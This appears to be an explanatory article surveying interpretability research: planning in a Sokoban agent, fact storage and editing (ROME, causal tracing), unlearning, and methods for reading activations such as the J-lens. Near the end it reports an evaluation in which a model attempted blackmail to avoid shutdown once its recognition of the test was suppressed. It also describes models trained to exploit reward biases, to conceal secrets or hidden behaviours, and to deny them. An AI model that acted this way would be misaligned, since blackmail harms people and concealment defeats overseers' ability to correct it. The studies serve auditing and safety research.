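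To turn the plan into a move, the network copies the box's path into the channels for the agent's own movement, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. Another group of channels picks out the direction stored at the agent's current square, and the final layers read the move from those channels. After the move, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the plan that the agent just carried out.

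### Testing the account

One test of this account used the agent's preference for short routes. According to the account, the network never measures a route's length, and the agent usually takes a short route only because it is complete sooner. The researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the agent's state, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each ending two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer route. When the longer route ended three squares short and the shorter route ended two squares short, the agent chose the shorter one.

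The agent had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. Another test used larger boards, with a small probe choosing the moves because the agent's final layers fit only the original size. On these boards, stored paths faded as they grew longer, and the agent could solve a zigzag level only up to 15 by 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 extended this limit to 25 by 25. Larger multipliers could leave the plan stuck in a loop while other values changed chaotically.

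There is no single figure for how much of the agent's play the account reproduces. Taufeeque and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would compare the agent's moves with those of a program that follows the rules without the trained weights. They did predict the channels' values from what is on the board and where the boxes and the agent go next. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real values, compared with 0.21 without the future moves. The researchers regard 0.66 as a lower bound, because yes-or-no labels can't describe a path that is still forming.

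The clear patterns come from averaging many kernels, and most individual kernels differ from the toy rule, often by a shift or an extra square. The researchers also can't explain how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save walking. They don't know why moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can make it switch to a worse plan.

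### Is it planning?

Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. The edits are strong evidence that the agent acts on its stored routes. Evaluation is harder to establish, because an apparent judgement that a route is bad may be a negative number spreading from a wall. But that number depends on whether the agent could push a box that way, which is a simple prediction about consequences.

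Taufeeque and colleagues make the larger claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They argue that the values in the path channels work partly as scores for routes. They acknowledge that these scores are unusual because they don't fall as a route gets longer, even though training penalised every step the agent took. A sceptic could accept the account of every kernel and still say that spreading values between squares is too simple to count as pursuing a goal.

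### Agents without a board-shaped state

Because each position in a channel of the agent's state matches a square on the board, the researchers could see a stored route as a line. They also had far fewer weights to read because the same kernels are used at every square. A kernel between two channels has nine weights, whereas a fully connected layer between two eight-by-eight grids has 4,096, and its rule for moving one square to the right could be different at every square.

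Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and extension kernels in four more DRC agents with different random starting points, and most of the four also had the competition between directions. This suggests the first agent was not a fluke, although all five agents have the same design and play the same game.

Bush and colleagues tried their probes and edits on other agent designs, with preliminary results. They found decodable plans in two DRC agents, one with one layer and nine ticks per move and the other with nine layers and one tick, and in a ResNet, an ordinary image network with no recurrent state. In the ResNet, the plan seems to form from one layer to the next within a single move, so the agent doesn't need to remember it between moves. Edits could redirect this agent too, but they had to be four times as strong.

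Bush and colleagues also report early evidence from a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. But that game also uses a grid, and the ResNet keeps a grid of activations in every layer where they looked for a plan. None of these cases shows whether the approach would work on an agent whose state has no spatial layout. For such an agent, they write, a researcher would have to probe all of a layer's activations together. Taufeeque and colleagues traced the mechanism only in DRC agents, and note that a transformer or an ordinary LSTM might learn a different algorithm.

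## Facts stored in a language model's weights

The plan in a Sokoban agent's state lasts for one level at most, whereas a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" relies on information stored in its weights during training. Researchers have tried to find out which weights hold a given fact, and whether they can rewrite or delete the fact by changing those weights.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

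Besides attention, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process the activations at each word separately and contain about two-thirds of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that their formula closely resembles a memory lookup:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the list of activations at one word, K and V are weight matrices, and f is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The layer compares x with every key to get a coefficient, then multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds up the results. This is much like content lookup in a table of slots, except that training fixes the keys and values, and the coefficients don't have to add up to 1.

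In a made-up example, a layer has three memories and receives the input x = (1, 1). Each memory's value is a list of scores for three possible next words.

| Memory | Key | Coefficient | "Paris" | "France" | "Europe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer's output | | | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The third key gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the third memory adds nothing. The layer's output favours "France", although neither of the two active memories favours it on its own.

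Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer language model. For each key, they found the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often topics, such as television shows.

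The values were harder to read. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the text that best matched the value's key. In the upper layers, the two matched up to 3.5 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.0004 per cent of the time, so the link is real, but for most values the top word was not the next word.

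An observer also couldn't work out the model's prediction by reading one memory at a time. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 memories. In at least 68 per cent of cases, as in the invented example, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single memory.

Research on *knowledge neurons* tries to tie a fact to a few of these memories. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) scored neurons by how much they contributed to a factual answer, then suppressed or amplified the highest-scoring ones. Suppressing them made the model express the fact less strongly, and amplifying them made it express the fact more strongly. The tests used only fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the paper left open how such neurons work together, an important question if hundreds of them are active at once.

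### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for whole layers instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, is a kind of patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
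3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one word, and let the model continue.

If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, the restored activation carried some of the information that the noise had destroyed. Repeating the third run for every layer and word produces a map of where restoring an activation makes the answer more likely.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward contributions accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. The effect peaked again at the end of the sentence, as expected, because the model is about to answer there.

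To test the role of the middle feed-forward layers, Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers at their corrupted values and restored states as before. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now had little effect, so its usual effect must depend on the feed-forward layers above it. They concluded that the middle layers take in a subject's name and add the subject's known properties, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence. They also guessed that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

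### Rewriting a weight matrix

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing a model's weights to change the facts stored in them. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a memory that turns a key k into an output Wk.

Suppose the aim is to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The new key, k\*, is the input that W receives at the end of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over many short pieces of preceding text. The new value, v\*, comes from a search for an output that makes the model answer "Rome" while changing as little as possible about how it completes "Eiffel Tower is a". ROME then replaces W with

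Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the output the researchers want and the layer's current output. The update adds this difference to the layer's output, in full for the key k\* and in part for keys that resemble it. The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer receives on a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the update's effect on those keys. The change has "rank one" because it is the product of one column and one row.

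A two-by-two matrix W is enough to show what C does. Suppose W returns its input unchanged, and its two outputs are points for "Paris" and "Rome". The edit should change the output for the key (1, 0) from (1, 0), one point for "Paris", to (0, 1), one point for "Rome". In the last column of the table, C is computed from the first two keys listed.

| Key | Before the edit | After, ignoring C | After, using C |
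|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), in the sample | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1), not in the sample | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

Without C, the edit also changes the output for the second subject, because its key overlaps with the edited one. Including C keeps that output exactly the same, but the model now outputs Paris for the third subject, which the sample missed. A large sample makes such gaps less likely, though the method still protects only the kinds of text that the sample covers.

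On a standard test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 22.2 per cent of the time before editing with ROME and 99.8 per cent afterwards. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) successfully applied ROME to a language model that isn't a transformer.

### Where the fact is and where to edit it

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, that layer should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it at each of nine layers in turn. Their score for an edit was the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability:

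score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

The correlation between the tracing effect and the score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores they could predict from the choice of layer and from tracing.

| Information used | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect only | 1.6% |
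| Choice of layer only | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Much of the 94.7 per cent may reflect failure at the last layer, because ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every other tested layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also held when the researchers scored edits on paraphrases and on similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, another set of facts or another way of locating them.

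They then made the task more like tracing. In some versions the edit had to erase or strengthen a fact, and in one it had to restore the correct answer when the subject was noisy. Across these versions and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation.

An edit can work in a layer that doesn't hold the fact, likely because each layer adds its output to a running total. Suppose layer 15 adds four points for "Paris" and no other layer adds anything about the tower. An edit that makes layer 5 add six points for "Rome" will change the answer, even though layer 15 still adds its four points for "Paris". Hase and colleagues propose that edits override stored information in roughly this way, but they didn't test it.

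In this example, tracing would correctly pick out layer 15, because it identifies which activations carry the fact while the model is producing its answer. Successful edits instead show where someone can insert a signal strong enough to change that answer. Tracing still helped to show that the last token of the subject's name is important, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. But researchers had often edited a location to confirm that it stored a fact, and Hase and colleagues' results remove most of the value of that check.

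### A patch that opens a hidden route

Patching can have the same problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace activity along one direction in a layer and leave the rest alone. Their toy network takes a number x and outputs the same number by way of three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit carries x to the output. The first also holds x, but it does not affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

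Suppose the network is running on the input 1, and a researcher patches in activity from a run on the input 5. Patching h₃ correctly changes the output to 5, but so does patching along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁, and the patch splits this difference between the two units, adding 2 to each. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This effect came through h₂, which is 0 on every ordinary input, even though the result seems to show where the network stores x.

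Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with the name that appears only once. To find where the model records the order of the names, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100 per cent the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

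| What they patched | In a feed-forward layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the component that has no effect on the output of the relevant later weights. Removing it made little difference in the residual stream but eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward layer. Patching the whole feed-forward layer made the model slightly more confident in the correct name.

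The same pattern appeared with facts in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues also showed that, over a range of layers, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction, and that this effect nearly disappears without the disconnected part. A ROME edit could therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain Hase and colleagues' result.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, and they see these cases as an ordinary feature of how networks spread information over many units. They also applied the test to h₃, the toy network's genuine route, and found that it too would count as an illusion. Raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the h₃ direction also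 has a disconnected part. Without that part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the feed-forward layer made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they see as a failure to find anything. They had reached about 85 per cent in a study of another model. Makelov and colleagues think a small figure can still matter, because several components contribute to the signal and one of them might shift the model's preference without reversing it.

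The reply shows that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test by itself. It is less successful at explaining why patching the whole feed-forward layer had no useful effect, since patching all three units of the toy network does change the output to 5. The layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that it is true of every layer where such directions appear.

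More recent work has tried to measure how common the problem is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, which can be harmless or activate hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models to create ground truth. The pathways are inactive on all the test sentences, and switching them off shows which interventions relied on them.

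The search for effective directions readily found the planted pathways. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", and the pathways caused unusual activity in individual neurons, 81 to 100 per cent of the search's successes came mainly through those pathways. Measuring the distance between the patched activations and natural ones did not help detect this. A better check was to force later neurons back into the range they have when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measure how much of the effect remained. This check became unreliable when a pathway kept every neuron within its normal range.

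In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions seemed to depend on abnormal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, the figure was about 30 per cent in a grammar task when the researchers kept the search away from the main directions. The low figures are only partly reassuring, because this check can miss some pathways. They also come from tasks about grammar and names, so they don't show how often edits to facts depend on abnormal activity.

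### Does the rest of the model follow?

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring edits to the facts stored in a model's weights, lists four things that researchers now expect of such an edit. The edit should change only the target fact and affect few weights, the new fact should hold in other wordings and contexts, and the model as a whole should get no worse.

A convincing edit should also change what follows from the fact. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also place the tower in Italy and tell visitors that the local language is Italian. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that the main methods often failed on related facts, and that giving the model the new fact in its prompt worked best. Later papers describe the same weakness. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that results get worse as the number of reasoning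 steps rises, and *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical consequences the most challenging category. These failures would be expected if an edit overrides an answer without replacing whatever else the model has learned about the subject.

Models reproduce even the edited fact less reliably than the early scores suggested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual evaluation with one closer to real use, making one edit at a time to a fresh copy of the model. Under the more realistic evaluation, ROME's success rate on one set of questions fell from 95.5 to 58.5 per cent, and to 41.1 per cent when the questions were reworded. The success rate of a fine-tuning method, which changes the fact by ordinary further training, fell from 100 to 61.1 per cent on the original questions. ROME is based on a theory of where facts are stored, but it did no better in this test than a method that doesn't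 use one.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts in models by training them on invented documents. Without precautions, the models tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

An edit can also leave a detectable trace. Because ROME adds a rank-one matrix, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) could use the altered weights to help identify the edited layer and the kind of relation involved. An inserted fact may therefore be easier to find than one the model learned in training.

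Researchers still use different methods to choose which layer to edit. *MoEEdit* (2026), which adapts editing to models that route each token to a few specialised subnetworks, picks the layer with the greatest causal influence. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, uses a default layer without tracing. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) supports a similar approach, since most of the facts it examined were best edited at the same layer. It also cites earlier findings that existing selection methods miss the best layer.

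Tracing can help in choosing which layers to edit, though the gains can be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers in a model that handles images and text. Edits succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time with tracing and 94.8 per cent without it. On a more demanding test of whether the edit carried over to related questions, the scores were 75.0 with tracing and 70.9 without it.

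Most of this evidence concerns short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that these are simply the easiest to test, and that other kinds of learning may be organised differently. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a single layer or a small block may not be enough to change a rule, which a model may have to apply in several forms.

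### Whether deleted facts remain

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge, such as private details or dangerous information, from a trained model while keeping the rest. The usual test is whether the model still produces the information. In the running-total example, a model that answers "Rome" would pass, even though layer 15 still adds its points for Paris. If further training weakened the override, the old answer would come back.

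Retraining a model on a deleted fact does little to show whether the fact was still in its weights, because the model could learn it afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore split the deleted facts into two groups. They retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other, whose facts nobody could guess from the first. On the second group, the model recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy it had before unlearning. The retraining had not supplied those answers, so the information must still have been in the weights.

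If a fact doesn't return, that is weaker evidence that the model has lost it, because the test may not have been strong enough to bring it back. Deeb and Roger also warn that an unlearning method may look more robust when tested on facts added late in training than it is on facts from the main training.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested its own method and earlier ones, and found that further training still restored nearly all of the performance each had removed. A method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed this recovery more than competing methods did, but less than training a new model without the data.

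In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to know exactly which weights hold a fact. They decided in advance where the facts would go, because comparing one localisation method with another cannot answer the question, since both could be wrong. They continued training language models with one billion and seven billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and invented people's personal details, such as phone numbers and birth cities.

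Researchers divided 1,200 of the people described in a model's training text into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Training on text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. The researchers then used unlearning methods to try to remove information about three groups while keeping information about the other three, and checked which weights the methods changed.

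The best current erasure methods stopped the models from giving the details, but they mostly failed to change the weights that stored them, and the details could still be recovered. When Boglioni and colleagues specified which weights a simple method should change, it erased the details well, and they were much harder to recover.

This need not conflict with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing was no guide even to erasing a fact, because they measured erasure by the model's answers, which an override can change without removing the fact. Location matters more when the test is whether any of the fact remains in the weights. LACUNA's facts are also unusual because training confined them to known weights. A fact from ordinary training may not be confined in this way, and then there would be no short list of weights to give the method.

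In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), resistance to relearning depended on which weights an unlearning method moved, and the total distance they moved was not enough to predict it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods the same and varied only the model. Models that represented the unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

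Developers can encourage this separation during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers unwanted knowledge into a dedicated part of the network so that developers can remove it later. After the removal, the model needed as much further training to regain the knowledge as a model that had never seen the data, and about seven times as much as one that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Developers must decide what to isolate before training begins, so the method can't help remove a fact from an existing model.

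## What a language model represents but does not say

A language model's weights store what it learned in training, while its activations hold what it infers about the current text. Much of what it infers never appears in its output. A model that completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" has probably identified a spider, although "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Several methods turn activations into words, and researchers have tried them on ordinary models and on models they had trained to keep a secret.

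### Reading a layer as words

After its last layer, a transformer multiplies the residual stream (the running total of its layers' results) by a fixed matrix W, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix at an earlier layer:

scores = W h

Here h is the list of activations at one token. The few highest-scoring words are roughly what the model would output next if it stopped at that layer.

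*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model that gives hints about a secret word without ever writing it. When the word was "smile", the logit lens showed the word's probability peaking clearly between about layers 30 and 37.

The logit lens works only if the earlier layer stores a concept in the same form as the last layer. Suppose a middle layer stores "spider" in its first activation, and later layers move it to the second, which W turns into the word. Applying W at the middle layer would miss the concept because the second activation is still empty. The lens is therefore most reliable in late layers.

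### Three features in two neurons

Reading neurons one at a time is even harder because a network can represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose two neurons have to represent whether a text is in French, whether it is about food, and whether it is a question. The network can give each feature its own pattern across both neurons, with the three patterns 120 degrees apart.

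An observer reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's pattern, adding the results, and setting the total to zero if it is negative.

| Features present | Neuron values | French reading | Food reading | Question reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Food | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Question | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
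| French and food | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron responds to all three features, so no single label fits it. The readings are correct when one feature is present. When two are present, the readings still identify both, but at half strength. When all three are present, their patterns cancel, and the neurons show the same activity as when none is. Superposition works only when few features are active at once.

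In a real model, nobody knows the patterns in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to find them. Like the autoencoders in the Atari studies, it learns to rebuild a network's activations, but it usually has far more units than the layer it reads, and training keeps most of them at zero on any one input:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's pattern and each a is its strength, which can't be negative. Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most.

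Some features are active on so much text that they reveal little. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies a feature's average strength by log(1/d), where d is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. A feature active on one token in a thousand scores ten times as high as an equally strong one active on half of all tokens.

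### The J-space

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a different way to read activations as words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how activations in a middle layer tend to affect what the model says later:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(middle layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

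scores = W × norm(J h)

The derivative measures how much a small change at token t would alter the final layer at that token or a later one. The researchers averaged it over token positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. The function norm rescales the result, as the model does before it applies W. In the spider example, J would link the first activation to the second, so the J-lens would recover the word. If J left its input unchanged, the method would be the logit lens.

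Averaging matters because a concept has different effects in different prompts. In the spider sentence, the spider concept raises the score for "8", and elsewhere it might raise the score for "web". Over many prompts, these specific effects should mostly average out, leaving the concept's general tendency to make the model say "spider".

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the activations. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations produced by combining a small number of directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights.

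### Testing report, control and reasoning

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. To test the model's reports of its own thoughts, the researchers told it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens. When they replaced the activations' component along the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount along the "Rugby" direction, the model said "Rugby".

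To test deliberate control, researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. The J-lens showed "orange" partway through the word "crookedly". When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Telling the model to ignore a concept also made the concept appear in the J-lens more often than giving no instruction did, though much less often than telling the model to think about it.

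Reasoning is the most informative test because the swapped concept is not itself the answer. Replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed its answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model used the concept to compute the answer, and that the result was not just due to the "ant" direction already containing some "6".

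The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the output, so we would expect changing them to change the output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also found each concept's representation without the J-lens, by averaging activations, and split it into parts inside and outside the J-space.

| Swap succeeded | J-lens directions | Part inside the J-space | Part outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item (new item among the top five outputs) | 88% | 59% | 5% |
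| Two-step question (new answer ranked first) | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the first test and about 10 to 15 per cent in the second. In the first test, the researchers scaled both parts to the same length, although the inside part is normally about a quarter as long as the outside part. The comparison therefore shows which directions are more effective at equal length, but it overstates how much the inside part normally contributes.

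When the researchers swapped the outside part but held the concept's J-lens values at their original level, success fell from 28 to 6 per cent on the two-step questions and from 5 per cent to zero on naming. I find this more convincing than the swaps alone because it suggests that even the outside part works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

The swaps worked less well when the researchers tested one concept in many uses. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the capital, language and continent in the model's answers. Across 16 such uses of countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the correct new answer rank first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, which were only weakly present in the J-lens before the swap.

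### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations at any layer, and typically about 25 of its directions were active at once. A share of variance doesn't measure importance, as with the easy and hard facts in the section on Othello. Experiments that changed or removed the J-space content give a better idea of what the rest of the activations can do.

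In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens in every case, so the model used the same decodable word in some tasks and not in others.

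In another experiment, the model continued a text with fixed-width lines and broke them in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet the J-lens showed no numbers, and swapping the J-lens directions for numbers didn't move the line break. When the prompt asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the J-lens, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

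The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. Doing this across a wide band of layers cut accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It had almost no effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions or judgements of whether a text was positive or negative. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

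Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) conclude in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the method favours "coherent" features, roughly those whose effects grow through the layers in a consistent way. Consistency matters because the J-lens averages effects across contexts. If raising an activation makes "danger" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, and the J-lens would miss it even though the model used it every time.

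### What Gurnee and colleagues claim

In global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from neuroscience, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar role in a language model, because the model can report the J-space's contents, control them to some extent and use them in different tasks.

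They don't claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a walkthrough that reproduces a small example on an open model, also concludes that the results don't settle that question. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who both helped develop global workspace theory, mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with one of the company's researchers. Ostrow and colleagues explain some of the J-lens results without taking a side on the comparison with a workspace.

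Gurnee and colleagues also list limits of the J-lens. It can name only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the concepts relate, and some lists make no sense to the researchers. In the first third of the network, the J-lens finds almost nothing, and the researchers don't know whether the content is missing there or the method fails to read it.

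The most practically important experiment examined content the researchers had not planted. They gave Sonnet 4.5 an invented scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens while the model was still reading. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such words and fragments. Without them, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Its harmless behaviour had apparently depended partly on recognising the test.

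### Secrets with a known answer

When a word like "fake" appears in a reading, researchers have no known answer to check it against. They can create one by training a secret into a model and asking investigators to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to believe that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and to exploit those biases while hiding that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered this objective.

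Gurnee and colleagues later tried the J-lens on the same model. Even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", the lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias". The J-lens showed neither word in a model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens didn't show them in the model that had it. But the researchers already knew which words to count. An investigator who didn't know the objective would have had to notice them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

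Cywiński and colleagues compared inspection with questioning directly. They trained three kinds of model:

- One gives hints about a secret word.
- One follows an instruction that reaches it in an encoded form.
- One answers as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman.

When asked, all three gave answers that denied or concealed their secrets. A smaller language model was then used to guess each secret with the help of different methods.

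The most effective methods only changed the conversation given to the model. In prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In another method, the model writes the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. These methods revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped with these two secrets, but less.

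When prompts asked directly for the secret word, almost no method recovered it. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without the word appearing in its activations, so there is nothing for inspection to find. On ordinary prompts, where the model has to use its secret, internal readings improved the guesses in most cases. The same readings from a model without the secret generally did not help.

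### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

In *AuditBench*, a larger comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

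The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and the researchers gave it one additional tool at a time. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue outside a conversation | Control over the input format | 58.0% |
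| User messages for the model to write | Control over the input format | 53.2% |
| Replies for the model to finish | Control over the input format | 51.6% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | Reading and changing activations | 22.3% |

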